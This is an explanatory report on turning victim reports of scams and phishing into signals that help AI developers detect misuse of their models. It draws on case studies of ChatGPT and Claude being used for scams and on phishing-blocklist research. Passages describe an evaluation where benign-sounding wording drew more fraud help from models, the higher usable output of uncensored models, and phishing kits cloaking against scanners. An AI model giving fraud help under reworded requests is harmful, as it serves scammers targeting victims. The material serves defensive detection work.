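# Turning victim reports into misuse detection signals for AI developers

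## What AI developers and victims each see of misuse

Companies that offer AI models to the public forbid fraud, harassment and other abuse, and they search their own records for users who break these rules. Those records show what users ask a model to do, but rarely what happens to the victims afterward. Victims can describe the harm, but they seldom know whether a model was involved, let alone which one.

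An AI developer here is a company that trains a model and usually also serves it to users. A victim report is an account of harm or attempted harm from the person targeted or someone acting for them. A reporting channel is anything that receives such reports, such as a police website, a spam button or a form on a social network. The practical question is how a victim report could become a misuse signal, which is information specific enough for an AI developer to find or prevent abuse of its model.

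### One scam, four partial records

A text message offering high pay for trivial work, such as liking social media posts, went to an apparently random set of British mobile phones. One belonged to an investigator at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) reports that a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in Cambodia, had generated the text. The group mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages into Chinese and Chinese answers into English, Spanish, Swahili and other languages. People who answered the text moved to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram. Eventually the scammers asked for money, as a deposit, a handling fee or a cryptocurrency purchase. One Telegram message told a potential victim to buy £20 of cryptocurrency and transfer it to an unnamed merchant.

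OpenAI had the prompts, the translations and the account details. It also had messages from some of the targets, including demands for refunds, because the operators had pasted them in. It had no record of the payments themselves, and it says its "limited visibility" made it difficult to measure how far the scam reached. In an earlier romance scam, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), the chats mentioned transfers of thousands of dollars, but the company again could not see whether anyone had made them.

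WhatsApp saw a different part of the scam. It encrypts its chats, so it learns their content mainly when a user reports a sender or group. WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone* says that a report gives the company the last five messages from that sender or group, the sender's or group's ID, and the time and type of the messages. That might capture the move to Telegram, but not the original text message or the payment. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, worked with OpenAI against the same Cambodian scam centre. Its *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) argues that scammers deliberately move people through many services so that each has "only a limited view".

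Cryptocurrency exchanges held the payment records in this case, whereas in many frauds a bank would hold them. One "employer" named repeatedly in the ChatGPT conversations was Lightning Shared Scooter Co (LSSC), which took deposits from people who believed they were buying electric scooters to rent out. The Canadian exchange Newton, citing reports from its users, warned customers about the company in *Notice and Caution regarding Lightning Shared Scooter Co LSSC* and could name the currency and payment network that LSSC mostly used. An exchange can also see who paid, how much, when and to which wallet. These records would not show that somebody had used a language model to persuade the customer to pay, and Newton's notice does not mention AI.

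Victims can report their losses to Scam Tracker, where the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a North American consumer organisation, publishes complaints. In one complaint (BBB, 2025), a person in New Jersey reported sending LSSC $3,075 through the exchange Kraken between 5 May and 22 July 2025. The complaint gives a company name and a web address, but it lists the scammer's phone number and email address as "unknown" and doesn't mention any AI tool. The victim probably couldn't have noticed one, since a competent translation looks like ordinary writing.

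Only the company name links this loss to OpenAI's case, and OpenAI has not verified what LSSC is, so the New Jersey victim may have dealt with different people. If they were the same people, they kept receiving payments for seven weeks after OpenAI announced its bans on 1 June.

### How developers search their own records

The large AI companies handle misuse in much the same way. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the process for its model, Claude. The company learns of concerning activity through detection tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners or public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where they can, who the user was. They ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the safeguards, and share some of what they learned.

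Some detection tools are classifiers, automated filters that judge one exchange at a time. Anthropic runs them on users' messages and on Claude's answers, before or after delivery. Other tools look for patterns across accounts. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that groups large numbers of conversations by topic. The company used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which it could not have identified from any single conversation. People still make many of the judgements. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* notes that OpenAI relies on human reviewers as well as automated systems.

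Misuse is hard to detect in translation requests. An honest employer could send a message such as "Your earnings arrive once you finish today's tasks" (an invented example), and a request to translate it into Swahili would look innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places translation, code edits and website building in a "gray zone" where only the context separates ordinary work from abuse. *Clio* found a more basic failure, in which existing classifiers missed content that did break the rules when it appeared in translation requests. The same few company names recurred across the Wrong Number group's conversations, which helped give the group away.

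Sometimes a developer cannot detect misuse even with the full conversation. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 invented characters on a network of dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions to the model resembled those for an ordinary role-play product, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the deception as "not visible from inside any exchange". Anyone who saw the studio's advertisement knew that it presented the service as fully human, but the model's logs did not contain that claim. Some users had also begun to suspect a bot, and the studio's own software tracked which ones.

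Victim reports carry context that AI developers lack, and developers already take in some outside information. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company began investigating a Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists user reporting alongside the company's own detection, although the target of a scam may not be a Claude user.

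Some scam targets do appear in a developer's records, because they ask its model for help. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people ask ChatGPT to help identify scams millions of times a month, and up to three times as often as others use it to run them. In principle, a developer could compare a suspicious message that one user pastes in with text that its model wrote for another. But the person pasting it wants advice and may not expect to be filing a report.

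### From harm to action

For a victim report to change anything at an AI developer, five things have to happen.

1. The person notices the harm. LSSC's recruits often had reason not to: schemes of this type pay early members just enough to keep them engaged, and OpenAI saw real people defending the companies on social media.
2. The person reports it, which takes time, effort and some willingness to admit having fallen for it.
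3. The report reaches a body that can use it. BBB warns consumers, a securities regulator warns investors, and neither has an obvious reason to think of an AI developer.
4. Somebody links the reported item to a product and then to an account on it. This is attribution.
5. Somebody acts, by banning the account, fixing the safeguard or warning others.

Most of the LSSC complaints were reported but not attributed. BBB had one on file, for a loss of $5,250, on 24 April 2025, more than five weeks before OpenAI published its case. The complaints did contain indicators, which are reusable traces of an operation such as web addresses, phone numbers and wallets. BC Securities Commission's *Lightning Shared Scooter Co., Ltd* (2025), a warning from the regulator in British Columbia, listed seven web addresses for LSSC on 23 June, but not the one in the New Jersey complaint. Each body had information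 that the other could have used, and an AI developer would have needed something more, such as the text of a message, to search its own logs.

Four measures help in judging any reporting channel, and a made-up case shows how they relate to each other. Suppose scammers send 1,000 fraudulent texts in a week. A channel receives 125 reports, 100 about those texts and 25 about harmless messages mistaken for fraud.

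- Coverage is the share of all harmful events that reach the channel: 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
- Report accuracy is the share of reports that concern something harmful: 100 out of 125, or 80%.
- Attribution succeeds, let us say, for five of the 100 accurate reports. That is 5% of those reports but only 0.5% of the harmful events.
- Delay is the time from the start of an attack to a report, a block or a removal, and it means little without both end points. If a text arrives on Monday, the target reports it on Thursday and the developer bans the account on the Wednesday after, the delay is three days from attack to report and nine from attack to ban.

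A single traced report can expose an account that sent messages to a thousand targets. If each target has an independent 0.5% chance of producing a traceable report, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. For a romance scammer who works on ten people at a time, the chance is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5%. Low coverage therefore hurts detection most for small, patient frauds, which can also cost each victim the most. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because if the scammer wrote every message with a model that keeps no records, none of the reports can be traced.

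Real delays can be much longer than in the example. The New Jersey victim reported 101 days after the first payment and 23 days after the last.

### What a report can be used for

The most direct use of a victim report is to find the account behind the harm and close it. This requires tracing the reported item to a product, and then to a user. Sometimes a simple indicator is enough. OpenAI describes a case in which the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. More often the victim has only a piece of text, a voice recording or an image, and tracing it requires special methods.

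Usually nobody even identifies the AI product involved. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much language models help fraudsters. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) observe that incident reports "rarely specify which AI models were used" and seldom record whether existing safeguards worked, though they give no count. The institute's public summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, makes the weaker claim that reports "do not always" name the model. The gap is unsurprising, given the evidence the LSSC victims had. Naming one model might not be enough either, because scammers combine tools. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies to its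 paid human workers, and a third model for the profile pictures.

Open-weight models put a stricter limit on finding accounts, because anyone can download one and run it on their own machine, leaving its developer with no usage records. Even identifying the model with certainty would not lead the developer to an account. Anthropic faced a similar limit in Mali, where a Claude user had built a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so banning the user interrupted the design work but did not shut down the platform.

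Mai and colleagues also give a reason to expect determined fraudsters to move towards such models. They put fixed series of twelve questions about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company bosses to 14 models, and graded how usable the answers were on a six-point scale. Across all models, 5.6% of answers scored four or more, the level at which material is ready to use. The figure was 22.5% for "uncensored" models, which are open-weight models whose safety training has been removed. The study did not test which models criminals choose. The Wrong Number group did not need an uncensored model, because ordinary models will translate chat messages.

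A report needs much less detail to help reveal a trend. The television station WPXI drew on BBB's complaints to describe LSSC losses of between $1,000 and $55,000 in 17 American states, with payment in cryptocurrency and recruitment through friends and family. Nobody had to identify an account or a model to see that pattern and warn people about it. However, this is a trend in fraud, not yet in AI misuse. To tell an AI developer that its product is part of the problem, somebody has to attribute at least a sample of the reports to that product, though not to individual accounts.

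Developers can also use reports to build a new detector or test, and this may be the use least affected by missing information. Mai and colleagues used databases of past incidents to identify the typical features of a fraud, including who the target is, how contact begins and how long the scammer spends building trust. They turned these into scenarios, which police and policy experts then checked. This didn't require the incident reports to name a model. They asked each question in an openly criminal version and a harmless-sounding one. The harmless wording elicited more help, and a developer can work on that weakness without knowing who has exploited it.

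A victim who forwards a scam message can give an AI developer something to look for, even without knowing who wrote it. For example, the Wrong Number scammers offered more than $5 for a single TikTok like. Some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand, so the offer was over 500 times their price. A developer could search its own logs for similar offers in many languages, and may find the scammers' accounts without tracing the victim's message. This works only for accounts on the developer's own service, and only if the offer passed through the model in a recognisable form.

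## Reported phishing websites, blocklists and takedown

Victim reports have long had a clear route to action against phishing websites, which imitate a bank, a postal service or another trusted organisation to collect passwords and card numbers. Someone who reports a phishing site can give its web address. Anyone who receives the address can open the page and judge it, and browsers can then block it for everyone. Nobody needs to know who built the page or with what software. Researchers have measured this system since the 2000s, so there is good evidence of how much reports achieve and where they fail.

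### From a report to a browser warning

Suppose someone in Ohio gets a text about an unpaid delivery fee, with a link to a fake US Postal Service (USPS) page. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) studied 690,502 phishing domains from July 2021 to October 2024 and found that only Facebook was imitated more often than USPS. The attacker has bought a domain, the registered name in a web address, from a company called a registrar, perhaps for as little as a dollar. The page sits on a hosting company's servers, and its code often comes from a phishing kit, a ready-made package that needs no technical knowledge to install.

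The person in Ohio can report the link to USPS, the browser maker or a public reporting channel. PhishTank takes reports from anyone and lets volunteers vote on whether each page is phishing. OpenPhish gets web addresses from partner organisations and sorts them with its own software. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an association of banks, internet providers, security companies and law enforcement agencies, runs an exchange where members share addresses. Organisations that phishers impersonate also forward reports from their customers.

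Reported sites have to be checked, and PhishTank relies on volunteers to do this. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Phishing Reports on Twitter* (Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh, 2021) followed 1,000 new submissions to PhishTank. The volunteers reached a verdict on 724, typically within 12 minutes, and judged 639 to be phishing and 85 harmless. The researchers examined the other 276 themselves and found 119 phishing pages, 120 harmless ones and 37 that had already gone offline. About a fifth of the submissions were therefore harmless pages, and the volunteers left roughly one in six of the real phishing pages (119 of 758) unconfirmed. Anyone relying on PhishTank's downloadable list would have missed those 119, because it contains only confirmed pages. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton had already warned in 2008 that PhishTank's volunteers made mistakes and that people could deliberately poison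 its data.

Google Safe Browsing is the blocklist with the widest reach, because Chrome, Safari and Firefox all use it. Before Google adds an address, its systems visit the page and check the content, since a mistaken entry would block an innocent website. *Catch Me (On Time) If You Can* (Bell, Paterson and Cavallaro, 2019) describes one way for a program to check links against the list. The program stores a short code calculated from each blocked address. When a user opens a link, the program calculates the link's code and looks for it among the stored codes. If it finds a match, it asks Google's servers for the full version of the code, because two addresses can share the same short code. If the full version also matches, the address is on the blocklist and a browser can show a warning instead of the page. Microsoft's SmartScreen protects Edge users in a similar way.

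A browser warning leaves the phishing page online. To take the page down, the hosting company has to delete it or the registrar has to cancel the domain. These organisations act independently, so browsers may block a page that is still online or keep blocking one that disappeared months ago.

### How quickly a report leads to a block

To time a blocklist's response, a researcher needs to know exactly when a page was reported and whether it really imitated a trusted site. In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) knew both because they built and reported the pages themselves. With PayPal's permission, they put 2,862 harmless copies of its login page online between May 2019 and January 2020. They reported most of the addresses at once to Google, APWG, PhishTank and several other organisations, then checked six desktop browsers for blocking at least every ten minutes for a week.

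Blocklists took as little as 55 minutes on average to block plain phishing pages after they were reported. Many real phishing pages, however, redirect visitors from one address to another or use cloaking, which shows an error message or a harmless page to any visitor that looks like a security scanner. These techniques raised the average to as much as 2 hours and 58 minutes and made a block up to 19% less likely. The figures are now old, and the test favored the blocklists because the researchers used a Google reporting channel that was not yet open to the public and that bypassed the usual filtering of reports.

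With real phishing sites, the bigger problem is often that nobody has reported them yet. In *PhishLang*, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2024) searched for new sites between September 2023 and January 2024 and examined a sample of 2,500. Google Safe Browsing already blocked 51% of the ordinary phishing pages when they were found. The researchers reported the rest, and coverage rose to 84% within a week. SmartScreen's coverage rose from 34% to 74%. The study had no comparison group of unreported pages, and Google would surely have found some of the pages anyway. Still, a page that a blocklist accepts a few hours after a report was probably missing because the list's operators hadn't come across it, not because it had fooled their checks.

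Phishing reports are much less effective when they don't reach anyone responsible. Some people post phishing addresses publicly on Twitter, and a 2021 study by Saha Roy and colleagues collected 16,486 such tweets from 701 accounts between June and August. The tweets contained 11,139 different addresses, of which 87% were phishing, and 31% of the addresses were still online a week later. Registrars and impersonated organisations replied to only 752 tweets. When they did reply, the page went offline after a median of 403 minutes, compared with 1,172 minutes for a sample of removed pages whose reports got no reply. Removals were also faster after tweets that named the responsible company in a hashtag, with a median of 847 minutes against 1,591. Neither comparison proves that the reply or the hashtag caused the removal, because companies may reply to cases they are already working on.

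### When the victims arrive

A fast response to reports can't help people who visit a phishing page before anyone reports it. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how many victims visit that early. They worked with a large financial company whose server logs contained traces of visits to fake pages, because many of those pages load logos and other images directly from the genuine company's website or send victims there after stealing their details. The logs sometimes also show which customer made the visit.

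Between October 2018 and September 2019, the logs captured traffic to about 39% of the known phishing sites that imitated this company. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. The address appeared in a phishing feed, a shared list of suspected addresses, almost nine hours after the first visit. By then, 63% of the victims had arrived. Browser warnings worked once they began. Two hours after detection, the attacks were less than half as effective as before, and after seven hours they were at most a tenth as effective.

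At least 7.4% of the customers the company could identify later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average five days after visiting the page. So a company can still protect many victims after they have given away their passwords, and this one used the logs to secure tens of thousands of accounts.

The 21-hour average doesn't reflect the attacks that matter most. The largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims. The biggest ran for 259 days on a hacked website and drew 145,306 visits from identifiable customers, even though phishing feeds listed 41 of its addresses during that time. Some kits create many folders on one website, each with its own address, so blocklists have to add them one at a time.

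### Why delays of minutes, hours and weeks can all be correct

The delays reported in phishing studies range from under an hour to more than a year, largely because the studies measure between different events. Suppose the attacker in the USPS example registers the domain on 1 March and puts the page online on 14 March. The first victim visits at 10:00 that day, somebody reports the page at 18:00 and browsers block it at 19:00. The block comes one hour after the report, nine hours after the first victim's visit and 13 days after the registration. The domain stays registered until the registrar cancels it on 26 March, 12 days after the block, although the host may have deleted the page on the evening of 14 March.

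Lim and colleagues measured the time from a domain's registration to its appearance in a phishing feed. For domains that attackers had apparently registered themselves, the median was 16.3 days, but the average was 206 days because some took far longer. For the remaining domains, which the study treats as hacked websites, the median was 86 days. These figures don't measure how long victims were at risk, because an attacker may leave a new domain unused for weeks, and the time for a hacked website includes the period before it was hacked. The study recognised attackers' domains mainly by their names, such as misspelled brands or random letters, and counted everything else as hacked. The "hacked" group probably includes many domains that attackers had registered, since established websites are usually much older than 86 days.

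Domains stayed registered for an average of 11.5 days after they were first listed. This is also an upper limit on how long they were dangerous, since a page can go offline while its domain stays registered.

For links on social media, the measured delay before blocklisting depends on which post the timing starts from. Using data from 2017, Bell and colleagues timed each link from the first tweet that contained it. An earlier study had timed every tweet separately, which makes a blocklist look faster. If a link is tweeted again an hour before it is blocked, that tweet adds a one-hour delay to the average, even if the link first appeared weeks earlier. Bell and colleagues found that many links were added to Safe Browsing within six hours of the first tweet, but a significant number took at least 20 days. These figures may also be out of date.

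Average and median blocking times usually leave out sites that are never blocked. Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh found in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022, later extended with data up to May 2023) that Safe Browsing took a median of 51 minutes to block phishing pages on attackers' own domains. But their main table shows that it blocked only 74% of those pages within a week. The other 26% have no delay to count, and including them would make the blocklist look slower.

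Takedowns can also appear faster on a reporting channel that receives addresses later in an attack. Pages on PhishTank went offline a median of 132 minutes after appearing there, much sooner than pages reported on Twitter. However, 24% of a PhishTank sample was already offline when it appeared there, compared with 4% on Twitter, so PhishTank probably received many of its addresses later in the attack.

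| Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay | Source and period of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a test page | Browser block | 55 minutes on average at best, up to 2 hours 58 minutes with evasion | Oest and colleagues, *PhishTime*, 2019–20 |
| First sighting on Twitter or Facebook | Safe Browsing block | Median 51 minutes on attackers' own domains, 6 hours on free website builders | Saha Roy and colleagues, 2022–23 |
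| First victim's visit | Listing in a phishing feed | Almost 9 hours on average | Oest and colleagues, *Sunrise to Sunset*, 2018–19 |
| Tweet that got a company's reply | Page offline | Median 403 minutes | Saha Roy and colleagues, 2021 |
| Registration by an attacker | Listing in a phishing feed | Median 16.3 days | Lim and colleagues, 2021–24 |
| Listing in a phishing feed | End of registration | 11.5 days on average | Lim and colleagues, 2021–24 |

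### Which sites the lists miss

The feeds overlap little. Of the genuine phishing addresses in the 2021 Twitter reports, only 4% also appeared on PhishTank and 13% on OpenPhish. Newer data show a similar gap. Lim and colleagues collected APWG's addresses for 39 months and those of six other feeds for only the last five, yet the other feeds added 68,673 domains that the APWG data lacked. Nobody has a complete list of phishing sites, so nobody can calculate what share of them a blocklist covers. Every percentage in these studies is a share of the sites that researchers or reporters found.

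Blocklist coverage also depends heavily on where a page is hosted. Phishers use free website builders such as Weebly, Wix and Google Sites. In their free-hosting study, Saha Roy and colleagues compared 31,405 phishing pages on 17 such services with an equal number on attackers' own domains, all shared on Twitter or Facebook between November 2022 and May 2023. The researchers did not report the addresses to the blocklists, so that the results would measure what the lists found without their help. Within 24 hours, Safe Browsing had blocked about 83% of the pages on attackers' own domains but only about 31% of those on free website builders.

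The paper's exact numbers are inconsistent. Its main table gives 74% and 18% after a week, but coverage after a week can't be lower than after a day. Its separate results for the 17 services average about 45% when weighted by the number of pages on each. The gap is wide in every version, but its true size is uncertain.

Free hosting hides several of the usual warning signs of phishing. A page on Weebly shares Weebly's domain, so it appears to be many years old. The median domain age was 13.7 years for a sample of phishing pages on free website builders, compared with 71 days for ordinary phishing sites. The Weebly page also uses Weebly's security certificate, which keeps it out of the public logs of new certificates that many detection systems monitor. A blocklist can't block the whole domain without blocking all the legitimate websites on it.

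Takedown depends a lot on the company that hosts the page. The researchers reported every phishing page to its host. Weebly, 000webhost and Wix each removed between 59% and 65% of the pages it hosted, with median removal times under two and a half hours. Google Sites removed 8% and WordPress 5%.

Well-known brands tend to get faster protection. In Lim and colleagues' registration data, the median time from registration to listing was 42 days for all domains but 12 days for those that imitated the ten most popular targets. For USPS and the Russian online shop Ozon, it was less than a day and a half. The researchers suggest that these two may monitor more actively, or that the phishers who imitate them may use simpler methods. Being well known does not guarantee fast listing, though, since the median for Microsoft was 440 days.

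The hardest phishing pages to catch are those that hide from the people and programs checking them. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 phishing kits from 2020 to 2023 and found that 46% contained lists of internet addresses to block, including those of search engines, security companies and research institutions. One kit blocked any visitor whose internet provider's name included the word "University".

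Phishing pages that use cloaking to hide their content from blocklist crawlers can stay unblocked even after a direct report. Before building its test sites, *PhishTime* tracked 4,393 real phishing addresses that imitated PayPal and reported any that the blocklists did not yet include. Two hours later, 183 were still unblocked. Of these, at least 146 used cloaking, and 96 went offline before any browser blocked them. A few showed the fake login form only after visitors did something to prove they were human, such as solving a puzzle or moving the mouse.

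Hosting companies also have difficulty with phishing pages that hide themselves. In Saha Roy and Nilizadeh's 2023–24 sample, the share of ordinary phishing pages that hosts had removed rose from 39% to 61% after the researchers reported them. For pages that hid themselves with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser, the share rose only from 6% to 19%. A host that opens such a link may see nothing wrong and close the case. A victim's screenshot can confirm that the page is phishing, and *PhishTime* found that reports with a screenshot and the page's source code can get hidden pages blocked faster.

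### What a takedown removes

A screenshot of a phishing page has to be taken while the page is still online. PhishTank takes one automatically for every submission, but the 2021 study by Saha Roy and colleagues found that 29% of these screenshots showed a site that was already offline. Those reports still contain the page's address, but not its wording, design or code.

An AI developer would probably need a phishing page's content more than its address. Someone who asks a model to write a fake login page may not have registered a domain yet, so the final address may never appear in the conversation. The developer could instead search its records for an unusual phrase or a block of code from the finished page. This requires a copy of the page that includes its source code, which a screenshot leaves out.

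Other useful evidence is on the server, where visitors can't see it. The phishing kits that Ousat and colleagues examined contained 456 email accounts and 353 access codes for Telegram bots, automated accounts that pass the stolen data to the phisher. An AI developer could compare these email addresses with those of its users. But when a host wipes the server, the files disappear unless somebody has saved them. The researchers had the kits only because a security company and a public archive had kept copies. They didn't study takedown or look for AI-written code, so it's still unknown how often a saved kit would lead to an account with an AI developer.

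A takedown can also break the link between a scam message and the page it led to. *Sunrise to Sunset* examined 68,502 phishing emails that people had forwarded to the financial company and matched 21,244 of them to websites in its data. Only 4% of the emails contained the address of the final page. The rest sent the reader through at least one other address, and some of those chains could not be reconstructed later. An AI developer trying to learn whether one user had produced both the email and the website would face the same problem.

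Phishing pages should still be taken down quickly, since every hour online can bring more victims. Copying the visible page first takes very little time. The software in the free-hosting study saved a screenshot and the source code of each page it found. The files on the server are harder to preserve, because usually only the host can legally access them and they may contain stolen information. Ousat and colleagues queried the Telegram bots for 101 days and received the details of 370 credit cards. A host that kept such material would have to protect it, and probably could not give all of it to an AI company.

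### What carries over to AI misuse

Public records connect a phishing site's web address to a registrar and a host, so a victim doesn't need to know whom to complain to. An AI-written scam message may be just as obviously fraudulent, but nothing in it identifies the company whose model wrote it. There is also no checkpoint like the browser where somebody could block the message for everyone, and a model can reword it in seconds.

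AI developers should therefore expect to receive few reports directly, and a larger share of those to be wrong than on PhishTank. About a fifth of PhishTank's submissions were wrong, even though anyone could check them by opening the page. Volunteers could confirm that a message is a scam, but not that a particular model wrote it.

The financial company in *Sunrise to Sunset* offers a more promising precedent. It matched phishing addresses that other people had reported with its own logs and found victims who had never complained. A developer could search its logs for the text or code of reported pages, much as it could for the Wrong Number group's job offers. Such a search would find only part of the abuse. The financial company's method worked for only 39% of the sites, because it relied on phishing sites loading images from the company's servers or sending victims there.

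Banning an account would often come too late for the current victims. Once a phishing page is online, it works without the model that wrote it, and most of the victims have already visited by the time a feed lists the address. A ban could still prevent the attacker's next page or interrupt one of the few very large campaigns that run for months. It helps sooner when scammers need the model throughout the scam, as the Wrong Number group did to translate its chats.

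Much online fraud also falls outside the phishing system. *Scam Pandemic*, a study of 467,323 domains with COVID-19 themes from the first four months of 2020, found only 1,047 (0.22%) on phishing blocklists. Most of the others had never been classified, so the figure doesn't show how many were fraudulent, but the study described defences against other scams as less mature. The scooter-rental scheme LSSC asked people to invest money, not to enter their bank password on a fake page, so a volunteer who checked its website for phishing could reasonably have voted that it was harmless.

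## Phishing emails reported by employees and the public

People reach a phishing page through a message, and anyone who receives the message can report it. A large employer can measure the coverage, delay and accuracy of such reports by sending phishing emails to its own employees.

### A report button for 21,000 employees

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes an experiment that the Swiss university ETH Zurich ran with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Five linked to a fake website and three had an attachment. They asked employees, for example, to check their company password or open a parcel delivery note. The employees knew that their employer sometimes ran such exercises,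 but not that researchers were studying this one. The company also gave these employees and about 6,300 others a button in Outlook for reporting suspicious emails.

The participants reported 11,035 of the 117,864 simulated emails, or 9.4%. Only 29% of participants ever used the button, for simulated or real mail. Office staff who used computers all day reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, while branch staff who mostly worked in a single program reported 7.6%. Reporting also varied by email, from 6% of recipients for the least-reported one to about 17% for the most-reported.

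These rates may be too high for ordinary phishing. Two-thirds of the participants saw a warning above each simulated email that it looked suspicious. The warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds and probably prompted some reports as well.

The reports came in quickly. About a tenth of all reports arrived within five minutes of the email's delivery, a fifth within 15 minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. However, only about 1% of recipients had reported the email after five minutes.

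Lain and colleagues also looked for signs that people grew tired of reporting, and found none in 15 months. Reports increased when the company introduced two new simulated emails in August 2020. But the burden was light. Each participant received a simulated email about every two months, and 90% of those who reported anything sent in six emails or fewer. Someone who gets several scam messages a day might tire of reporting them.

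Employees who received confirmation that they had spotted a phishing email reported more emails than those who did not. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the feedback because everyone in the first group had caught at least one phishing email, while the second group included people who had only reported harmless ones.

### What the employees got right and wrong

On average, 68% of the reports were accurate, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. These figures evidently include the simulated emails, which were phishing by design and made up most of the reports. Employees also reported 7,191 real emails, of which 3,531 were harmless, 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, and 1,289 (18%) were malicious. Even with spam counted as correct, accuracy on real mail was only 51%. Accuracy is likely to be closer to these lower figures in a reporting channel that doesn't use simulated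 phishing emails.

Employees' accounts of their own actions also differed from the company's records. The reporting button came with a checkbox for employees to say they had opened the link or attachment. In 13% of the reports on simulated emails, the employee ticked the box although the company had recorded no click. Lain and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, but some of these employees may have been right, because the company could not see when somebody opened an attachment and closed it without activating the code inside. Either way, counting victims by such a checkbox would give the wrong number.

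Most participants who fell for an email never reported it. Of those who entered a password or activated an attachment and were not then shown a training page explaining the trick, only 6% reported the email right away. The reports therefore came mainly from people who had recognised the attempt, so they are good evidence of what attackers were sending but do not reliably show who was harmed.

### What the company did with the reports

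Each reported email went to a commercial anti-phishing system for a second check. This system could run tests that would have delayed ordinary mail, such as following every link. It could also use stricter settings, since a false alarm at this stage would not block anyone's mail. IT staff saw the verdicts on a dashboard and could confirm or overturn them.

The staff had to decide only 689 of the 7,191 real cases themselves, or about one and a half a day, and they overturned the system's verdict 50 times. The company could therefore handle many inaccurate reports, and could even encourage employees to report whenever they were in doubt.

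During the last five months, the company also searched its incoming mail for messages similar to those reported, within a 20-day window around each report. From 918 reports of real phishing, it identified 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails, about 31 per report. Another 1,534 emails carried malware. These figures count emails the company could have caught after an early report, and the study does not claim that it stopped all of them in time.

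### Public reporting in the UK

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has offered the Suspicious Email Reporting Service to the public since 2020. People forward a suspicious email, a contractor called Netcraft analyses it, and the NCSC tries to get any malicious website removed. Tetbury Town Council's *55 million suspicious emails reported by the public* (2026), a reposted police notice from June, gives the latest totals: 55.7 million reports, which led to the removal of 250,000 scams across 443,000 websites. That is one scam removed for every 223 reports and one website for every 126.

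The number of reports per scam removed has risen. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence*, its review of 2022, recorded 7.1 million reports and 40,000 scam campaigns removed, or about 178 reports for each. By November 2025, the NCSC reporting page listed totals of 48 million reports and 237,000 scams. The next 7.7 million reports added only about 13,000 scams, or nearly 600 reports for each. This last figure is rough because the published totals are rounded, but the increase is clear.

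NCSC explains that Netcraft had usually found the malicious sites already by other means, and the reporting service gets no credit for those, so it doesn't follow that nearly all the reports were mistaken. The removals it does get credit for rarely involve sites imitating the government, because NCSC searches for such sites itself. NCSC also thought that people were probably reporting the same attacks more often as the service became better known. A few enthusiasts also add to the total, with ten people sending more than 213,000 reports between them in 2022.

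Repeated reports add little for a takedown team that already has the phishing site's address, but they could be more useful to an AI developer because they show how far a scam has spread and whether its wording varies. If the same link kept arriving with dozens of different texts, that might be a sign that the scammers had used a language model.

British mobile users have a separate service for reporting suspicious texts, which they can forward to 7726 or report with a button in their messaging app. *New rules to protect people and businesses against mobile messaging scams* (2025), from the communications regulator Ofcom, estimates that people sent 100 million reports in the year to April 2025. Ofcom extrapolated this from the 89.8 million reports that four operators counted over 11 months.

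The number of websites removed is small by comparison. Neighbourhood Alert, a community messaging service, credits 7726 with removing 34,000 scams across 84,000 web addresses as of September 2025. The two figures cover different periods, so they don't give a proper ratio. Removal is also a poor measure of success here, since mobile operators mainly use the reports to update their own network filters, which block more than 600 million messages a year.

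*An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek, 2025) examined what people send to 7726. One operator gave the researchers its reports from March to July 2024, including 1.2 million reports of texts. These covered 530,555 different texts, because many people had reported the same message. The researchers sorted the texts with keywords, antivirus scanners and OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and compared samples of the results with their own labels.

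About 40% of the texts were scams and 35% were spam (unwanted advertising). Another 1% contained one-time passcodes, which may have reached the wrong phone. The remaining 23% contained links that no scanner had flagged, so the true share of scams could be from 40% to about 63%. Some people had probably reported harmless texts by accident, because phones show "delete" next to "delete and report".

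Even 100 million reports don't cover every kind of message. Many phones now use RCS, a newer format for sending texts over the internet. In a submission to Ofcom, Agarwal and Vasek point out that Google does not pass on RCS messages that users report inside its app, so mobile operators see only those that someone forwards to 7726 by hand.

### How many recipients it takes

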